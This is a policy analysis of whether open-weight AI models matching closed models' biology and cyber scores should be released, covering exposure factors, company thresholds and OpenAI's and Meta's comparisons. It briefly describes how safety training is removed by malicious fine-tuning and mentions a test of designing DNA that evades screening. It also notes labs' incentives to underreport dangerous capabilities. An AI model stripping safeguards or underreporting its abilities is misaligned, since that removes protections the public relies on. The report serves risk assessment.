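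The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Among possible misusers, the framework distinguishes ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams that can retrain a model fully, and actors with resources like the original developer's. These groups can build on each other's work. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues concede that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

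Enabling capability means the abilities that make a particular harm possible, and for an open model it includes whatever a well-resourced actor could bring out by fine-tuning. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover, which measures such as DNA screening strengthen. A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed society's resilience.

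The framework gives no numbers for any of this and relies on a holistic judgement. The same model could therefore be over the threshold in one country and under it in another. This is a reasonable way to describe risk, but it is hard to apply to open weights, which reach every country at once. Tse and colleagues do not settle whose resilience should count.

We also can't simply apply the proposed lower threshold for open models to the decisions of 2025. Anthropic ran its plan-drafting trial on a model without safeguards, so its threshold already applied to what the model could do without them. Lowering that threshold because an open model has no safeguards risks counting their absence twice. Some reduction still makes sense, because the developer of a closed model can monitor its use and ban users even when the model is below the threshold.

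Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after malicious fine-tuning | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Restricts the release or carries it out in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a defined red line | Suspends the release |

An open model equal to Opus 4 would be hard to place in the green zone because nobody could confidently say that a maliciously fine-tuned version was acceptable. The yellow zone is a problem for open weights because safety training is the only safeguard that remains after publication. An attacker can undo that training by fine-tuning the model on a small number of harmful examples, and can prompt the model itself to write them. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained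 model, have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

The framework's example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported in late August that Z.ai was about to release an open-weight model that the company said rivalled leading Western ones in cybersecurity. Staging gives defenders time to prepare and the developer a chance to stop. After the last stage, however, the weights are as public as those of any other open-weight model, so a model that was too dangerous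 for full release at the start is safe to publish at the end only if something else has changed.

### Putting a number on exposure

Anterola and colleagues express the same idea with their exposure factor, *sᵣ*, for a form of release *r*:

E[H*ᵣ*] = *sᵣ* × E[H]

where E[H] is the yearly harm that AI adds when the public can use the model through a hosted service. They break the factor down as *s* = A × C × T × D + L. Here A stands for attackers' access to the model, C for how much of its capability they can use, T for the volume of work they can put through it, D for the failure to detect them, and L for leaks. They set the factor at 2 for open weights. For a hosted service with safety filters it is 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the type of attacker, and for a service open only to vetted customers it is 0.001 to 0.09.

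The greatest exposure society can accept for a given model is the most harm it will tolerate divided by E[H]. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime. If society will tolerate at most $1 billion a year, it can accept only 1.5% of the exposure that public access would create. Releasing the weights would double the harm to $135.8 billion a year.

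The formula also gives the highest tolerable capability at a given exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that open weights have an exposure factor of 4, that the harm from hosted access doubles with every 10 points on some capability scale, and that society can just tolerate a hosted model that scores 60. Releasing the weights quadruples the harm at every score, so an open model is tolerable only if its hosted version would do at most a quarter as much harm as the model at 60. Harm falls to a quarter when the score drops by 20 points, so the limit for an open model is 40.

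In general, the limit falls by *d* × log₂(*s*), where *d* is the number of points over which harm doubles. The table uses invented numbers to apply this formula to other factors and to a much steeper rise in harm.

| Exposure factor | Highest tolerable score if harm doubles every 10 points | Highest tolerable score if harm doubles every 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 58 |
| 4 | 40 | 56 |
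| 8 | 30 | 54 |

The threshold should therefore be lower for open models, by an amount that depends on how quickly danger grows with capability. If danger grows slowly, models much less capable than the closed model may already be too dangerous to release openly. If it grows very quickly, the thresholds for open and closed models are so close that ordinary tests might not distinguish them.

One objection is that the exposure factor is a guess, as Anterola and colleagues admit. They use a factor of 2 for open weights for both low-skill fraudsters and state intelligence services. This is hard to believe, because the fraudsters may be unable to run a very large model and a state may be able to get a similar one elsewhere. The values also concern cyberattacks, not biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists the additional risk of open models over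 closed ones as unclear.

The survey by Williams and colleagues provides limited support. Experts guessed that in the influenza scenario AI added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk without protections and 0.1 points with them, a ratio of nearly ten. But the protections included DNA screening, so the ratio for closed weights and safeguards alone should be smaller.

For a model at parity, though, the size of the factor hardly matters. The presumption requires only that open release expose the world to at least as much harm as the closed model's release with its filters and bans. This is very likely, since anyone with the hardware can run the open model without those safeguards, and a hosting company can run it for people who lack the hardware. Guessing the factor becomes a serious problem when someone argues that an open model crosses the threshold despite scoring below the closed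 one. That judgment depends on how far the limit falls, which nobody has measured.

### Whether openness helps defenders more

Another objection is that the formula includes what attackers gain from open weights but not what defenders gain. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open models argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers', and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A closed model is not always a good substitute, because the refusals that kept SaferAI from finishing its test of Opus 4.7 would presumably also hinder a defender who asked similar questions.

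People disagree about whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders. He also opposed a ban, while acknowledging that one would shield companies like Anthropic from competition. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he called misuse for cyber or biological attacks his secondary concern. His first was the use of powerful AI by authoritarian states, a concern that applies whether or not the weights are open.

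Anterola and colleagues calculated their $67.9 billion total on the assumption that AI gives defenders no benefit. They found that if defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from common, low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain from more sophisticated attacks. These figures cover defensive AI of every kind, including closed models. To overturn the presumption, defenders would have to gain more from *openness* than attackers do, and the calculation does not measure that.

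The objection is weaker in biology. A company can often patch a software flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. Developers can also give vetted biologists working on defence access to capable models without publishing the weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists privileged access to leading models among the proposed defensive priorities. Vetted access would miss some laboratories that open weights reach, including those the developer has no practical way to vet.

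## The case that a threshold belongs to the developer that set it

The presumption works only if doubts about one company's model carry over to another company's model with similar scores. People who think a threshold belongs to the developer that set it deny that these doubts carry over. They see "ASL-3" and "High" as conclusions that Anthropic and OpenAI reach about their own models, using their own definitions, tests and rules for handling doubt. Nobody has put most open models through either procedure, so a matching score on a public test cannot place them over either threshold.

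### Three definitions of the lower threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want to know whether a model would help people of modest skill or means cause mass harm with biology, but each defines the threshold differently. The table compares the wording of Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's framework, and Google's framework as Anterola and colleagues quote it.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help is enough | Compared with |
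|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" them "create/obtain and deploy" weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not in the threshold, but Anthropic measures against the AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
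| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Help, in scenarios that Google uses as a reference, that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not in the threshold |

Anthropic's definition covers both making and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's covers only making one. A model that helped a novice grow a pathogen but not spread it could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

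Google defines its threshold by results. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can reach a cybersecurity threshold defined by ability without reaching one defined by expected harm. Harm also depends on how many people attack and how well their targets are defended. In biology, likewise, a model could drop below Google's threshold without changing if every DNA-synthesis company began to screen its orders.

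The choice of baseline can greatly change how much a model appears to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices complete a laboratory task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% of the time with those of 2023 and 40% of the time with a new open model. The model quadruples their success rate against OpenAI's 2021 baseline but only doubles it against Anthropic's 2023 baseline.

The companies also differ on how bad the harm must be. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's thresholds use the word "catastrophic" and Google's use "severe", but neither set gives numbers. California's SB 53 uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident.

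These differences could decide how a model close to the threshold is classified, but they are probably not the main obstacle to applying one company's threshold to another's model. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the three lower thresholds mean roughly the same thing. They add that the companies agree only in their wording and diverge more when deciding whether a particular model fits it.

### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

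Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biology testing of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI a month after Anthropic released Opus 4. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and were the only evaluations that outsiders could easily compare across companies. But of the three benchmarks that companies used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) still left room for higher scores, because models were close to the maximum on the other two.

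The companies described their other evaluations too briefly for anyone to know what the results meant. Anthropic did not publish the rubric for its plan-drafting trial or explain in detail how it arrived at its uplift levels. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had also not given the maximum score, which made the 5× level hard to interpret. They accepted that some secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but it was harder to see how knowing the range of possible scores, or who had done the red-teaming, could help an attacker.

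As a result, people rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's test. Ho and Berg gave the example of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's trial. Outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute and RAND, a research organisation, compared more models, but less often and sometimes without naming the models. Anthropic reported ten biology evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no sign that Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any.

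This is a good reason not to say that an open model has "crossed ASL-3", but it is a practical obstacle. Anthropic can download an open model and run the same trial on it, and it did test a DeepSeek model in early 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI would remove much of this difficulty if they routinely ran their private tests on the leading open models and published the results.

Ho and Berg also reached a verdict from published evidence, without the private material. They concluded that the companies' tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, partly because most did not involve physical laboratory work. But they thought the tests made the danger plausible, so Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. They thus agreed with Anthropic that nobody could rule the danger out. Someone with similar published evidence about an open model could reasonably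 conclude the same about it, without knowing how that model would do in Anthropic's trial.

### One decision from mixed evidence

Even with access to every test, outsiders would have no formula for deciding whether a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's results for Opus 4 pointed in different directions, and the company had to judge which mattered most. Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 2.53 in the plan-drafting trial. Anterola and colleagues report that it also had a ratio of 1.82 in a trial where people worked on virology protocols, for which Anthropic had set 2 as the level to watch for. A ratio of 2.2 for an open model would be acceptable by the standard of the first trial but a warning by the standard of the second, so an evaluator would have to know which trial to compare it with.

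A company also knows when to distrust its own results. In May 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could design DNA fragments that get past order screening. The model succeeded for seven of ten pathogens. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded for none, though it was stronger on most other biology tests. Anthropic thought its automated grader had wrongly marked down a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and said it did not use this test to decide whether a model crosses a threshold. An outsider who saw only the scores might have concluded that any open model with a few successes was more dangerous than Mythos Preview.

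Companies may also classify a whole product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, so the underlying model's weights have no official classification of their own. Anthropic's standard for models over its lower threshold fits open weights even less well. Under that standard, a developer should argue convincingly that people will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A developer that publishes its weights could do this only by showing that the model itself lacks the dangerous ability.

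### Thresholds that change

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. According to its record of changes, version 2.0, in October 2024, ended the practice of deciding in advance which tests would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. From then on, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Opus 4 therefore came under a policy with no overall pass mark, although Anthropic set levels for individual tests.

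Anthropic went further in Version 3.0, from February 2026, saying that it cannot give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It replaced the fixed lists of protections for future models with a request that developers make a convincing case that their models are safe. It also acknowledged that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

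Anthropic said it made the rewrite because preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are already out by the time such a trial finishes.

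Anthropic originally hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about the risks. If one of its models reached a threshold, the company would show its evidence to other developers and to governments and urge them to act too. In practice, its own uncertainty weakened its case, and it found that a precautionary decision did little to persuade others. That is a problem for anyone who wants to hold open models to the decision about Opus 4. But the ambiguity comes from the tests, regardless of who trained the model. A developer whose open model passes the same quick tests can't use them to argue that the risk is low either.

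By April 2026, the meaning of the thresholds was also in doubt. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes even the lower threshold. Anthropic has full access to its models and to tests that nobody else can see. If it can't tell whether its own model passes, an outsider with a few public scores has little hope of showing that an open model does or doesn't.

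The upper threshold, CB-2, had a different problem. A model crossed it if it could "significantly help" well-supported teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. In the same April card, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave such help if the wording was read literally, but that this reading missed the risk it had in mind. In May it changed the test to whether a model could stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In June, Anthropic judged that even its more capable Mythos 5 was below the new threshold.

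Anthropic has also changed how it interprets test scores. In May 2025, it counted a score above 80% on either of its long virology tasks as evidence that a model had crossed the lower threshold. A year later, it called a score above 80% on these tasks "notable". By then it was applying the lower threshold's protections to its new leading models by default and focusing its testing on the upper threshold. In October 2026, it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same biological protections as Opus 5. An open model that matches a recent Claude model may therefore be matching one that Anthropic protected largely as a matter of routine.

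Revisions like these can be sensible. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. But because of the revisions, anyone comparing an open model with "the ASL-3 threshold" has to say which year's definition and tests they mean.

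### Closed models with similar scores and different classifications

Developers have classified closed models with similar scores differently, so a similar score isn't enough to apply one developer's classification to another developer's model. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT in 2025, and OpenAI classified it below High. A few weeks later, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, though that model scored only about 35%, according to Anterola and colleagues.

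Both scores appear to come from the same version of the test, in which a question can have several right answers and experts average about 22%. Anthropic reported Opus 4's result under the heading "Multimodal virology", which fits the standard VCT because many of its questions include images. It is less certain that the two models were tested under the same conditions, because Anterola and colleagues give only a rounded score for Opus 4 and do not say which of their sources it comes from. If both models answered all 322 questions, the standard error of the difference would be just under four points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of nine points. But different prompts, or a different way of counting refused questions, could easily produce it. The scores are therefore good evidence that o3 was not clearly behind Opus 4 on this test, and weaker evidence that it was ahead.

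The mismatch also occurs within one company. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025, again without definitive evidence, although its VCT score of about 41% was statistically indistinguishable from o3's. The two decisions can't both follow from the VCT, but they may be consistent, because OpenAI had other evidence and believed that small improvements add up.

In 2025, Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below its critical level in biology, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began treating their own models as above theirs. Google reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro that November and later about Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, *BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold, an earlier warning level, and that Google applied precautionary protections to both models.

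Google and its rivals may therefore classify similar models differently because they have different rules for handling uncertainty, even if they largely agree about the danger. Anthropic's policy required it to treat Opus 4 as over the threshold as long as the company was unsure whether it was. Google could give a model in a similar position extra protection and still record it as below the critical level.

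In cybersecurity, developers' classifications diverged even though the test results were clear. Anterola and colleagues compare two closed models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic had dropped cybersecurity from its list of thresholds that February, so its policy had no cybersecurity threshold for the more capable model to cross.

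### Whether a lenient classification is reassuring

An open-weight developer could argue that because its model scores about the same as o3, it must also be below the threshold. That argument fails if OpenAI was too lenient with o3. Mythos Preview could break into networks even though Anthropic had no threshold for that ability, and a model could likewise have a dangerous ability even though its developer, applying a threshold leniently, judged it to be below.

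In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought it plausible that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all over the thresholds in their own developers' policies, even though none had the protections that crossing them would require. He put the chance at perhaps 35% for a version of o3 whose abilities testers had fully drawn out. All three models beat expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and he knew of no transparent public test that ruled the danger out.

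Greenblatt thought Anthropic's plan-drafting trial came closest to such a test, but Anthropic had published few details, and nobody had run the trial on o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. He thought the public information was consistent with Anthropic having based its uplift levels on the threat analysis it cited, but also with its having chosen them to get the result it wanted. He still considered Anthropic's biology testing the best of any company's. He wanted companies to state their uncertainty, preferably in numbers, and to have independent experts audit the tests and publish their own conclusions.

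A 35% chance is high enough to make o3's classification poor evidence that an open model with a similar score is safe. It does not show that OpenAI got o3 wrong, and Greenblatt did not think it likely that these models were over their thresholds. Ho and Berg add that every developer has an incentive to test too little or underreport what it finds, because a company that finds a dangerous ability has to accept delays and restrictions.

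The policies leave room for leniency. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies for SaferAI against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The scores show that outsiders would find it hard to tell if a company had misclassified a model, but because they cover only written policies, they do not show that any company has done so.

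Current law supports the view that a threshold belongs to the developer that set it. Stelling and colleagues explain that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 does not penalise a developer for missing a standard shared across companies. A developer with a vague or generous threshold is therefore harder to fault than one with a strict one.

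The view that a threshold belongs to the developer that set it is right about classifications. Nobody can declare an open model "ASL-3" or "High" just because it matches a closed model's score. But the lack of a classification is no reason to think the open model is safe. If it were, a company with no threshold could never release a dangerous model, whatever the model could do. The thresholds describe what a person could do with a model, and a novice with a pathogen is equally dangerous whoever trained the model that helped.

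### A shared minimum

The companies themselves treat the danger as a shared concern. In its policy, Anthropic presents its thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, though it does not promise to follow all of them if its competitors don't. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence. Google says its framework will protect society only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection.

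Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached them. Any company could still set a stricter threshold. They argue that common minimums would reduce the pressure to compete by lowering standards, because outsiders could check whether two companies were keeping the same promise. A shared minimum would also remove most of the difficulties with open models, since an evaluator could apply the same definition and test to any model, whoever had trained it.

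The proposal is most concrete in cybersecurity. A model would reach the minimum if it completed the simulated network attack at least once in a set number of attempts, within 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have reached it in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues include the token limit in the threshold because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens, and researchers have not found the point at which the gains stop. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because a private user can run them with more tokens than the evaluator did.

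For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposed minimum is a rate of progress at least five times the previous trend for at least three months. Anthropic's score on a combined capability index rose from 145 for Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview over 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast and the model stayed under the minimum. But although the threshold was designed for all developers, this calculation relied on Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic computed the index from benchmarks it had selected, and its scores are not comparable with the public version.

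A minimum based on a fixed test can also go out of date quickly, which is why Anthropic gave up such tests in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts at the network attack in February 2026, and two months later Mythos Preview completed six. Someone would have to keep replacing the test and set a new passing score each time. Anterola and colleagues have no body to do this, and they acknowledge that enforcement would need one with the power to demand audits.

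They could not set a minimum for biology. A suitable test would have to be hard enough that models don't already score near the top, accepted by experts across companies, and broad enough to cover a whole attack. No existing test meets all three conditions. The VCT meets the first two but covers only part of an attack.

They described what a biology minimum might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack and how unsure they are, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. A model would reach the minimum if, at the 90th percentile of those scenarios, it raised the chance of a successful attack by more than a factor fixed in advance, such as two. The help would also have to come at the stages that currently stop most attackers, such as obtaining materials and spreading the agent. Nobody has yet made those estimates with a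 method that several companies accept, though a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on one for the EU. Under this proposal, an expert-level score on the VCT is necessary but not sufficient. o3 and Opus 4 both meet that condition, and so would an open model that matched either of them on the VCT, but nobody has made the estimates needed to classify any of the three.

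## The case for comparing with models already in circulation

Developers have to decide whether to publish weights before anyone has made those estimates. One way is to ask only what a release would add to the models and tools that people already have. If anyone can download a model that is just as good at virology, publishing another gives a would-be attacker very little, whichever side of a threshold the two models are on. Parity therefore counts in favour of release here, although it counted against an open model in the argument for a presumption.

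The public could use Claude Opus 4 only behind Anthropic's classifiers, so an open model that matches it may give attackers help they could not easily get before. Releasing the first open model to equal a safeguarded closed one could therefore add a lot of risk. A similar model released a month later would add little, because attackers could already download the first.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. It recommends stating the increase as an absolute number, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues give a practical reason for measuring added risk in a 2025 GovAI policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody has good data on the total risk from a model,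 but people can compare two models on the same tests. Williams and colleagues think the approach is generally sensible but worry about the choice of baseline. A company can compare its model with unaided people, the technology of some earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's model, and may get a different answer each time.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used a comparison with models already in circulation when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how well their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) thought this missed the main danger, because a determined attacker would modify the model first. They tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b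 that such an attacker could make.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused requests, and trained it further on biology and on using a web browser, which had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. For cybersecurity, they trained another version on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a program or system to find a hidden string of text. They did not test AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because they considered the model far from the High threshold in that area.

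OpenAI wanted to know whether the modified model would reach High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. To judge how far the modified model was from High, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, which OpenAI had placed below that level. They ran the biology tests on a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model. The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the results for the version trained for biology.

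| Biology test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making a biological threat | Above the rough baseline of 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Above 63% (80th-percentile expert), below 80% (expert consensus) | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Fixing errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Below the median of 42% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
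| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Below 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Average of four SecureBio tests | No single baseline | About equal | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with a browser |

The modified gpt-oss's one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge means little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which tested the finished model instead of a near-final one, puts o3 ahead on that test, and Zhang gives the gap as 1.2 points. SecureBio also judged the modified gpt-oss to be less reliable than o3 and to give less detailed answers, although their average scores were similar.

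In cybersecurity, the specially trained version scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model broke through any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too soon or mishandling tools, which the extra training did little to fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably be noticed on a live system.

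OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

### How firm the two conclusions were

The conclusion about other open models was cautious in one respect. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models and gave most of them no browser, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But gpt-oss was still clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, the test closest to hands-on laboratory work. OpenAI noted that no open model was consistently best, so an attacker could use a different one for each task. A model that leads on a single important task can therefore add to the risk even if its average performance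 is ordinary.

The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found both competitive with the modified gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished the study before those releases, the modified gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High did not depend on the Chinese models, but the margin was small. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it was only a little better than o3. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's method under a nondisclosure agreement, reports that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so that test seemed especially important in keeping a model below High. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop it because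 it measured real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a major gap in the evidence.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from its outside reviewers, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. METR's task was also narrow, and did not include judging whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what could happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, heavily retrained the model and published the result.

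Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, reasoning that a developer can do little once the weights are out. This reasoning is questionable, because a mistake about how dangerous a model is becomes more serious when the developer can't undo the release. That is a reason to pay more attention to the total risk.

### The marginal-risk clause

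OpenAI had already allowed for comparison with competitors in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Under the section on marginal risk, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
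- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

The clause changes the safeguards a model needs but not its classification, so a model at High stays at High. It applies only if a competitor's model has actually crossed the threshold, not if that model simply hasn't been shown to fall below it. OpenAI didn't need the clause for gpt-oss because it judged the model to be below High.

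OpenAI would find it hard to use the clause to publish the weights of a model that *is* at High. If the competitor's model is open too, OpenAI would need safeguards that protect better than the competitor's after a determined user has tried to remove them. Filtering the training data is the most likely candidate, but a mild version did not work for gpt-oss. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half, and gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

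Another passage in the framework is looser. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed a threshold. That passage does not require a public acknowledgement or better safeguards than the competitor's.

Other developers take a similar approach to OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic said in its policy at the time that it might lower its protections if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because the added risk would be small. It said it would then also press for regulation in the United States.

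Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such clauses reliably. A company has to establish that the other model is over the threshold, which Anthropic could not do even for its own Opus 4. It also has to show that the other developer's safeguards are weaker, though some of them may be secret. Even if it gets both right, lowering its own protections can add risk, because more people may then use a poorly protected model or someone can combine two models with different strengths.

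European transport regulators use a similar rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) presents it as a parallel to marginal risk in AI. The parallel is imperfect because a new signalling system often replaces the one it is compared with, whereas a new open model adds to those already available. And as Williams and colleagues point out, an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

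### Meta's comparison with gpt-oss

Meta relied more heavily on comparison. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, which Meta tested alongside gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and its own Llama 4 Maverick. Meta chose these three as popular and capable examples of the models then openly available. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

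| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 23.8 | 40.7 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 22 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2 | 48.1 | 33.2 | 39.4 | 31 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7 | 47.4 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 33 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 15.9 | Not given |
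| Capture-the-flag challenges solved within ten attempts | 25.0 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 | Not given |

Because Code World Model scored no higher than the other open models, Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningful risk. Meta rated the model "moderate" under its own framework and published the weights.

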